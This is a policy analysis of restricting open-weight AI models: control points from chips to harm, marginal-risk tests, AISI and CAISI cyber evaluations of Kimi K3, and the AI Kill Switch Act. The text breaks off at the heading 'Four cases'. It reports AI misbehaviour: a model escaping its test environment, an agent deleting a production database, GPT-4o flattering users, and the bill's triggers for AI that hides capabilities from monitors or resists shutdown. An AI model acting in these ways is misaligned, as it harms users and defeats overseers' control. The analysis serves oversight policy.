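# Policy options for restricting open-weight AI models: kill switches, sanctions and rules for specific harms

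## What open weights are and where the law can still act

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in China, the United States and Europe publish such models. Researchers and companies like them because they can adapt the models to a particular job and keep their data on their own machines. Once a model is published, however, its developer permanently loses control of it. Through 2026, legislators and officials, especially in Washington, have sought to restrict some of these models through proposals ranging from shutdown orders and sanctions on foreign developers to rules about particular harms. Nearly all of the proposals would require someone to obey an order. Before asking whether a restriction is wise, one therefore has to ask who could carry out the order at each point between the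 making of a model and the harm it might do.

### Weights, hosted access and downloaded copies

A model's weights are numbers, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines as the parameters that fix the model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. To train a model, a developer's computers repeatedly have it predict the next fragment of a text, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and shift each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), a little over half a byte per parameter.

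Inference means running a finished model. The computer turns a user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights layer by layer, and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, leaving the weights unchanged throughout. Fine-tuning changes the weights by resuming training on a much smaller set of examples, such as a company's own code. This produces a new weight file, with which the model behaves differently, and takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training.

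The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers others only hosted access. They use the model on a company's computers, and the company can monitor their use or cut it off. When a US export directive of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that both would become unavailable to all customers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how access returned on 1 July with a new filter against the misuse that had worried the government.

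A downloaded copy is a set of weights that someone other than the developer holds and runs, beyond the developer's control. That same July, Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems. It first sent the attack logs to hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines, and this analysis sent no stolen credentials outside the company. An attacker with a downloaded copy would also have been free of the hosted models' filters.

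People can run an open-weight model themselves or use it through a company that runs it for them. Some of these models fit on a personal device, but K3 needs what the newsletter Interconnected calls "considerable" computing resources, so most of its users probably go through a company. Nobody can shut off the model itself, but that company can still cut off its users.

### Open source and restrictive licences

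People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developers give away. Open-source software comes with its code, under a standard licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Developers of open-weight models commonly withhold the training data and some of the code, and Özcan and colleagues point out that this prevents outsiders from rebuilding the model from scratch. Outsiders can still run and alter the model, which is what matters for most questions of danger. A statute about "open-source AI" could fail to cover K3 if a court read the term strictly. Willison observes that Moonshot itself consistently writes "open weight".

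Licences also vary. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for K3, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model free of charge but restricts large hosts, the companies that run a model for customers or store its weights for download. The restriction applies to businesses that sell "Model as a Service", which means letting third parties run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million from all sources over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Interconnected calls this threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Purely internal use and use through Moonshot-certified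 partners are exempt.

These terms protect Moonshot's income. The licence's only safety provision is a general duty to obey applicable law. Licences with stricter terms have not done much better. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it. A developer has to enforce a licence in court, against people it may never find. The K3 clause is still useful to governments, because it requires large hosts to have a contract with Moonshot, and a government can forbid its own companies to sign one.

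### The developers

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists K3 alongside DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, which many sources still call Zhipu. In the United States, OpenAI and Google publish open-weight models but mainly sell closed ones. Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights through its Llama series, released its first closed model in April 2026, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Thinking Machines, a newer American laboratory, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July. Europe's main developer of open-weight models is the French company Mistral. AI Central also cites a June 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

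### From chips to harm

A model passes through eight stages between being built and possibly harming someone, and different people can stop or shape it at each stage.

| Point | Who holds control | What a government could order |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, and data centres that rent out computing | A licence for exporting chips or for remote access to them |
| Training | The developer, and the provider of any closed model whose outputs the developer trains on | Safety duties for developers at home; limits on distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs |
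| Decision to publish | The developer | Tests before release, a licence to publish, or a ban |
| Storage and hosting | Hosts | Removal of the files, an end to the service, identity checks on customers |
| Download | The person or company downloading | A ban on acquiring the weights, for everyone or for public bodies |
| Modification | Whoever holds a copy | Duties on people who publish altered versions |
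| Use | Whoever holds a copy; for hosted access, the host too | Limits on use in government or in regulated trades |
| Harm | The person who commits the harmful act or sells the harmful product | Penalties, damages and product rules that apply whatever the model |

**Chips and training.** The US government already restricts chip exports, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule to address a gap in those controls, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Its control over chips is incomplete, since Z.ai trained GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to AI Central. US officials also accuse Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation to train K3, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce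 rejects the accusation, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. If the accusation is right, Anthropic also had some control over K3's training, through the accounts used to obtain Fable's outputs.

**The decision to publish.** Moonshot opened K3 to customers on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For the eleven days in between, K3 was in effect a closed model, and the Chinese government could have kept it closed with a single order to Moonshot. No other government was in a position to do so. The US government can demand tests or a licence from developers within its jurisdiction, but it has to bargain with foreign developers or threaten them. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) relays reports that the Chinese government is considering export controls on the weight files of Chinese laboratories' most advanced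 models.

Once the weights were out, control spread quickly to the companies that stored and hosted the model. Hugging Face stored the files. On the day of release, OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, offered K3 from seven providers, by Willison's count. Three days later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft's cloud customers could use it through the hosting company Fireworks AI. In late August, Moonshot was negotiating revenue sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report relayed by Slashdot's *China's Moonshot In Talks With Microsoft, Amazon, Google Over K3 Revenue Sharing* (2026).

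All three of those cloud companies are American, so hosting is the first point after publication at which someone would have to obey a US order. When Sharma wrote in early September, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The effect of such an order would depend on the size of the model. Few people can run K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights at home, so losing the big hosts would affect most of its users. It would have little effect on users of a model that fits on a laptop, because they can run it themselves.

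**Download.** Once people download a model's weights, control passes permanently to the public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI does not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

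A weight file is data that a computer can run without any contact with the developer. Copies are exact and cost almost nothing to make, and nobody keeps a list of who has one. A developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. If Hugging Face and the other large sites took a model down, newcomers would find it harder to get, and Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make a model much less accessible. But people who already had the model could keep running and sharing it.

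A government could forbid people to download open weights. Sharma doubts that an outright ban would be lawful in the United States, and she notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. One example is an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

**Modification.** Anyone who downloads a model can remove the developer's safeguards. Most modifications have ordinary purposes, but they soon make it hard to tell whose model it is. Casper and colleagues describe supply chains in which many parties, often in different countries, modify a model and pass it on, making it difficult to determine who is accountable for a harm. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, largely modelled the architecture of its Inkling model on DeepSeek-V3 and began its later training with text generated by Moonshot's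 Kimi K2.5. A law against Chinese models "and their derivatives" would have to settle whether Inkling counts as a derivative.

**Use and harm.** A host can monitor how its customers use a model, and a government can require it to. When someone runs a downloaded copy, usually only they can see how it is used. A government can then regulate use in settings it already supervises, starting with its own offices, or punish harmful acts after they occur. Laws that punish harmful acts can apply whether the model is open or closed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, but a law against making or distributing such images applies equally to someone who uses a closed model. Such a law relies on fear of punishment and requires an offender the government can reach. That makes it a poor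 substitute for preventing a harm on the scale of a pandemic, which is why the earlier points of intervention attract so much attention despite their difficulties.

### Summer 2026

The question became urgent in June and July. The government issued the export directive against Anthropic's two models on 12 June and lifted it on 30 June. On 16 July, Moonshot launched K3 and Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese developers found to have stolen from American ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The sanctions were still only a threat in early September, when Sharma wrote.

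On 23 July two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order the most powerful AI systems slowed or shut down. The announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), cites the Anthropic episode and the Hugging Face break-in, which it attributes to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment. Both cases involved closed models. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). K3's weights went online on 27 July.

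## Establishing what danger a release adds and what a restriction would cost

An order blocking a model protects people only from harm that would not happen without that model. If criminals can do the same thing with an older download, or with a closed model whose filters they know how to evade, blocking the release does little for their victims, while everyone else still loses the model. Added risk, which much of the literature calls marginal risk, is the danger a release creates beyond what existing models and tools make possible. Anyone drafting a restriction needs to estimate both the added risk and what legitimate users would lose, with equal care.

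### The added-risk test

Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others brought the comparison into the policy debate with a brief. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), they urged people to measure the danger of open models against that of closed models or older technology. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) then turned the comparison into a six-step procedure, checked seven studies of misuse against it and found six incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open weights had increased the danger to society, though they were not necessarily wrong.

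Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps do not settle whether to release a model, because the steps include no way to weigh benefits against dangers. Once that comparison is added, a drafter has five tasks.

1. Name the harm and the attacker. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since finding flaws in software and writing malware call for separate analyses. The attacker might be a lone amateur using published tricks, a professional team that can retrain a model, or a state.
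2. Establish what that attacker can already do with search engines, ordinary software, closed models and the open weights in circulation.
3. Measure what the new model adds, by running it and the existing alternatives on the same tasks.
4. Count the defences, both those in place and those that people could build in time, perhaps with the help of the same model.
5. Estimate what the restriction would prevent, given who would obey it and how soon an equal model would appear, and set that against its costs.

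The risk added by releasing a model can differ sharply from one harm to another. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could run the same searches on their own systems first. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because anyone could adapt an open image generator to a particular victim, run it on a phone or laptop, and easily remove the safeguards.

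In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the same approach in a report for the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report counts a danger as added only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the danger from lesser models and other technology, and greater than the danger from weights already in circulation. NTIA found too little evidence to say either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence needed to justify a restriction under this test may emerge only after the weights are public. And it cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to publish another.

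Much of the evidence from 2024 is now out of date. NTIA wrote that year that no model, open or closed, helped with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. Kapoor and colleagues knew then of no malicious users who had automated the search for software flaws with an open model. The method of assessing danger has changed too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) was produced jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes the open-weight GLM models. It recommends that developers test the most dangerous version of a model that a capable attacker could produce by fine-tuning it, rather than the version they release. It also warns that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for amateurs, so the amateurs' lack of skill offers little protection.

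Tse and colleagues' other main addition is to ask developers to review the cumulative trend in danger across releases from time to time. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release passes a test that compares it with its predecessor, yet after ten releases the total danger may have grown a great deal. A regulator could track this growth by comparing each new model with a baseline fixed at a certain date.

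### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

NTIA advised the government to track how long open models take to match closed ones. This lag matters for the fifth job on the list because it indicates how soon a dangerous capability will be available without a company overseeing its use. In 2024 people could only guess at the lag. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites public comments that estimated it at six months to a year and a half, as well as Meta's objection that nobody could give a general figure.

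In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding exploitable flaws, with difficulty ranging from the level of a technically minded beginner to that of an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

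The other kind of test used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. A range named The Last Ones imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model just under seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

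The lag for AI capabilities in general is similar, at four to eight months according to outside data cited in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Kimi K3

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published K3's weights, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment covers The Last Ones and a public benchmark named ExploitBench. In ExploitBench, a model receives 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn each into a working attack. The highest level of success is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

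| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws turned into arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The average score for the American models comes from Shen's South China Morning Post article *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and the zero for GLM-5.2 from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

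Both headlines are accurate, but they compare K3 with versions of the American models that most attackers cannot use. The evaluators switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. An attacker choosing a tool in late July could use a closed model with its safeguards on, try to trick it into helping, or download GLM-5.2. K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2. It got six steps further into the network on average, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best closed models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

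UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They caution that the test range has no human defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a deliberate path for the attacker. They also note that K3's overall cyber rating rests on ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. They tested the model as Moonshot served it, so the results don't cover a version that a hostile expert had retrained. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* broadly supports their conclusion. It found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, though K3 produced no verified solution on the firm's hardest set of problems.

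The K3 figures also show a problem with Tse and colleagues' recommendation to scale scrutiny to a model's distance from the closed frontier and apply only light measures to models well below it. That distance helps predict what will become available next, but it does not measure harm. K3 was well below the frontier, yet it could complete an attack that GLM-5.2 had usually abandoned about a third of the way through. When the best closed models improve quickly, an open model can become more dangerous even as it falls further behind them.

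Moonshot's next model came much closer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, finds that open-weight models still lag closed ones by broadly the same amount, but that the models anyone can download have become more capable. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic released in June. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on one of these ranges K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to be meaningful. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. Neither model completed the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had completed, and the tests again included no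 human defenders.

By November, anyone in the world could download a model that matched, on these ranges, one that the US government had barred to foreign nationals in June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

### The evidence on biology

AISI warns against extending its July estimate to other fields. In biology, the published tests give clearer evidence of models' knowledge than of how much the models would help an attacker.

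By 2025, AI models had outscored human experts on a test of virology knowledge. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* describes the test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built to measure skill at troubleshooting difficult virology experiments. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a closed model released that year, scored 43.8%.

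Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI studied what tampering with it could achieve. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well. By NTIA's third condition, gpt-oss-120b therefore added little on this task. It also illustrates the cumulative problem, because several developers had reached a high level within months of one another and none had added much beyond the others.

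CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than American models do, but this difference matters less when users can remove a model's safeguards.

A high score on such tests does not show that an amateur could make a virus. The amateur would still have to obtain materials, work with them and repeat failed experiments, and NTIA pointed out in 2024 that information may not be the hardest part. A drafter would want a trial in which three groups of novices do harmless laboratory work, one with an unguarded open model, one with a guarded closed model and one with only the internet. The difference between the first two groups' results would measure the risk that openness adds, at least for novices. If the guarded model helped almost as much, a restriction on open weights alone would miss most of the problem. Kapoor and colleagues argue more generally that people should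 examine how well closed models' safeguards work before assuming that those models are safer.

### What a restriction would cost

At the developers' advertised prices, the open models cost less to run in AISI's tests than the Claude models. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

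Only part of the difference between these particular models comes from openness. DeepSeek could have kept V4-Pro closed and sold access at the same price. Open weights add competition among hosts, because if one raises its price, customers can use the same model elsewhere or run it themselves. A ban on publishing would remove this protection against price increases, and a ban on the model itself would also remove the low price. Attackers benefit from cheap models too, as in the $42 attack.

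**Competition.** Open weights spare a new company the expense of training its own model. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the computing prices of early 2024, and anyone could then build on the result. Several hosts and many smaller developers can compete to sell one open model. But open weights do little to reduce concentration in the AI chip market. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter of 24 July, relies heavily on the benefits of competition and of letting organisations use cheaper models for routine work. It gives no figures for these benefits, and its lead signatory sells chips to nearly everyone who runs such models.

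Researchers need a model's weights for some studies of how it works internally, and AISI uses open-weight models for part of its safety research. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and nobody outside can then repeat experiments that used them, but a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as someone keeps it. To find out where a model's bias came from, however, researchers also need its training data, which developers seldom publish.

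**Control over data.** A hospital or bank that could no longer run an open-weight model would have to send its records to another company, which could also change the model without asking. Some closed developers promise not to keep customers' data, but the customer has to trust the promise.

NTIA applies its three conditions to benefits as well as dangers. If an equally good open model already exists, blocking a new one deprives users of little and prevents little harm. Users lose the most when the new model is much better or cheaper than anything else they can download, which is also when its added risk is likely to be highest. A restriction can reduce this loss by delaying a release instead of forbidding it. Z.ai voluntarily delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. It first gave selected security partners access, then opened a hosted service, and published the weights after finishing its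 safety tests.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

The letter of 24 July, whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike, concedes that open weights carry risks of their own but describes openness as one of the most important routes to safety. The signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI regardless of the law, so defenders need models of similar ability to find weaknesses and respond to threats. They also argue that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company's staff, that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure for society.

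Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that his company had ever wanted to ban open-weight models. Anthropic sells closed models, and he acknowledged that people suspected a commercial motive. He wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would protect companies like his from competition and do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses.

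He disagreed about defence, and thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Biology worries him most. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. To answer the question, he would require every sufficiently capable model to be tested before release.

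Both sides have some evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the letter, since the company's staff turned to an open-weight model after hosted ones refused to examine the attack. But the obstacle was the hosted models' filters, and a closed developer could remove much of it by giving vetted security teams a less restricted service. The letter's comparison with open-source software also has a weakness. When volunteers find a flaw in a program, its maintainers release a fix and most users install it. With open weights, someone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep using the version that has it.

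The lag can also help defenders. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate of cyber risk in 2024 on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. Defenders who can use the best closed models are now several months ahead of attackers who rely on open ones, and can use that time to repair their systems. Small organisations that cannot afford those models, or cannot send their data to them, do not have this lead.

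Amodei's tests would settle less than he hopes. The AISI ranges measure how well a model attacks an undefended network, not how much it helps defenders. To learn which side gains more, researchers would have to put attackers and defenders on the same range and repeat the contest with the new model available to neither side, to both, and to defenders only. If attacks succeeded more often when both sides had the model than when neither did, open release would be making matters worse in that setting. The contest in which only defenders had the model would show what vetted access could achieve.

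Investigators could test the result against records from real networks, noting which model an intruder used, where they can tell, and whether organisations repair newly discovered flaws faster than criminals exploit them. In biology no such contest is possible, so the comparison has to be between how long an attacker with the model would need and how long it would take to detect an outbreak and to make and distribute a treatment. The answers could well differ between cybersecurity and biology, and a law that treats "dangerous capabilities" as a single category would then be wrong about one of them.

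### An illustrative example: what a five-month delay achieves

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a new open-weight model would enable ten extra successful attacks on small hospitals every month, and a government can block it completely. Without the block, the model would enable 240 extra attacks over two years.

If no equal open model appears in that time, the block prevents all 240 attacks. If another developer publishes an equal model after five months, the attacks begin then, and the block prevents 50.

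The number of attacks a block prevents depends on when hospitals improve their defences. Suppose that they can halve the rate of attacks with five months of work on their systems. Without the block, they suffer 50 attacks during those months and 95 in the remaining nineteen, or 145 in all. With the block, they suffer only the 95 if they do the work during the delay, because they are ready when the equal model appears. If they wait until the danger is visible, they suffer 50 attacks while they catch up and 70 afterwards, or 120 in all. The block therefore prevents 50 attacks in the first case and 25 in the second.

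In the simpler case without better defences, if legitimate users pay $9 million a month more while the model is unavailable and the government spends $20 million to set up and enforce the rule, a block that lasts two years costs $236 million, or just under $1 million for each attack prevented. A block that an equal model overtakes after five months costs $65 million, or $1.3 million for each attack. The gap is no larger because the equal model ends the extra cost to users at the same time as it makes the attacks possible again. The shorter block costs more per attack only because the fixed $20 million is spread over fewer prevented attacks.

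Even a short delay can be worth a lot when the risk is a catastrophe. If the model had a one in a thousand chance each month of enabling a pandemic that cost $1 trillion, a five-month delay would avoid an expected loss of about $5 billion. This estimate depends almost entirely on the monthly probability, which nobody has measured.

For cyber capabilities, the five-month case is the realistic one, because K3.1 Pro's weights came out about five months after Mythos 5. The case with no equal model would require every developer able to build one, including those in China, to keep it closed.

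## Writing a shutdown order: what the AI Kill Switch Act would reach

A kill switch is the technical means of stopping an AI model or cutting off its users. A shutdown order is a government order that requires a company to use its kill switch or to limit the model less severely. Congress has not yet passed a law authorizing such orders against AI companies. The fullest proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced in the House in July 2026.

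Lieu told CNBC in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). That is true of downloaded copies, but less clearly true of open-weight models hosted by large American companies, since the bill does not exempt those companies.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. The amount the developer paid is irrelevant, so cheap or subsidised chips would not exempt a Chinese model. The Act does not specify whether to use prices from the time of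 training or current prices. If a developer used $120 million worth of computing and cloud prices then fell by a quarter, the same computing would cost $90 million, and the model might no longer be covered.

A company comes under the bill only if it meets three conditions at once:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism.
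- Together with its affiliates, it took at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

A developer that only publishes weights probably fails all three. It does not operate the model for anyone, it earns nothing from the downloads, and a download is hardly "similar" to a hosted service, because the user gets the model itself.

The revenue condition has a drafting problem that affects closed models too. The revenue must come from "such technology", which Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* takes to mean a single model. On that reading, the bill would not cover any model in its first calendar year on the market, since a new model earned nothing the year before. Developers replace their best models so often that the newest and most capable would usually not be covered. If the phrase means all of a company's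 expensive models, the big closed developers qualify easily. The sponsors presumably intend this second reading, and a few extra words would make it clear.

The bill exempts anyone who operates a model, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university that ran Kimi K3 for its own researchers would be exempt no matter how much computing power the model took to train.

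The Secretary would have to revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered system by rule within 90 days of enactment, and again every year. Each time, the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the system's capabilities and how its weights are made available. This last factor is the only reference in the definitions procedure to how a developer releases a model, and the procedure does not specify whether releasing weights openly should make coverage more or less likely. A Secretary worried about open weights could lower the revenue threshold for companies that publish them, or a different Secretary could exempt those companies because they cannot do what the law requires, but downloaded copies would keep running under either rule.

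### What would trigger an order

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. In 2025, OpenAI voluntarily moved users back to the previous version of GPT-4o.

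Having the switch does not by itself let the government order a company to use it. For that, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has already occurred. There are four kinds, and none counts if it happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
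- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the incident involving unintended conduct requires harm. *AI is already too powerful*, an August op-ed by Lieu (2026), describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database and then said it should have asked first. If the deletion counts as an unintended goal, it could have given the Secretary power over the model behind the agent, provided the company and model met the other conditions. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident.

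Deliberate misuse is the main worry about open-weight models, but it fits the list of triggers less well. When a criminal directs a model to attack a hospital, the model is following its user's instructions and may not be hiding anything. The government could argue that the developer did not intend the attack, but it would then have to show ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The ten extra attacks a month in the hospital example above might never reach either figure in a single incident. Even if a trigger were met, a shutdown order would not stop an attacker who had already downloaded a copy of the model.

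### An order from start to finish

A company has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, though the Secretary can act sooner on other information. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but does not need their consent. If the Secretary issued an order at noon on 1 March 2027, the deadlines would be as follows.

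| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as practicable | The company carries out the order, preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users where it can, and confirms compliance |
| Noon, 3 March | The company petitions the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force |
| Noon, 8 March | The Secretary decides, if the company petitioned at the last moment; silence counts as refusal |
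| 30 April | The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |

The company has those 60 days to go to court. It can file without waiting for the Secretary's answer, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Under general administrative law, the court could suspend the order in the meantime if the company persuaded it to. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so a full shutdown would cost it nearly $10 million in sales before the Secretary had to respond.

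After the company confirms compliance, the Secretary must verify it through an audit, an inspection or the company's records, and must report the incident and the order to Congress. The bill does not say when an order ends or what a company must prove to have it lifted. The bill would be better if orders expired after a set period, perhaps 14 days, unless the government made new findings to continue them.

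### What ten days of disobedience would cost

The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the required switch. Before imposing a penalty, the government would have to give notice, offer a hearing and weigh factors such as the company's culpability and good faith, so the actual penalty could be much lower.

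Even the maximum penalty might not deter the largest companies. If a model brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, its owner would lose more revenue by obeying a full shutdown order than it would pay in penalties for refusing. A lawsuit would put more pressure on such a company. The bill lets the Secretary refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to order compliance, and executives who defy the court risk being held in contempt.

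The bill also excuses a violation that results from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This exception makes sense for a faulty incident report, but it extends to emergency orders. A company that tried to stop a model, found that a software fault had disabled the switch, and fixed it ten days later could argue that it had broken no law, even though the model had kept running. The exception should not apply to emergency orders.

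### Four cases

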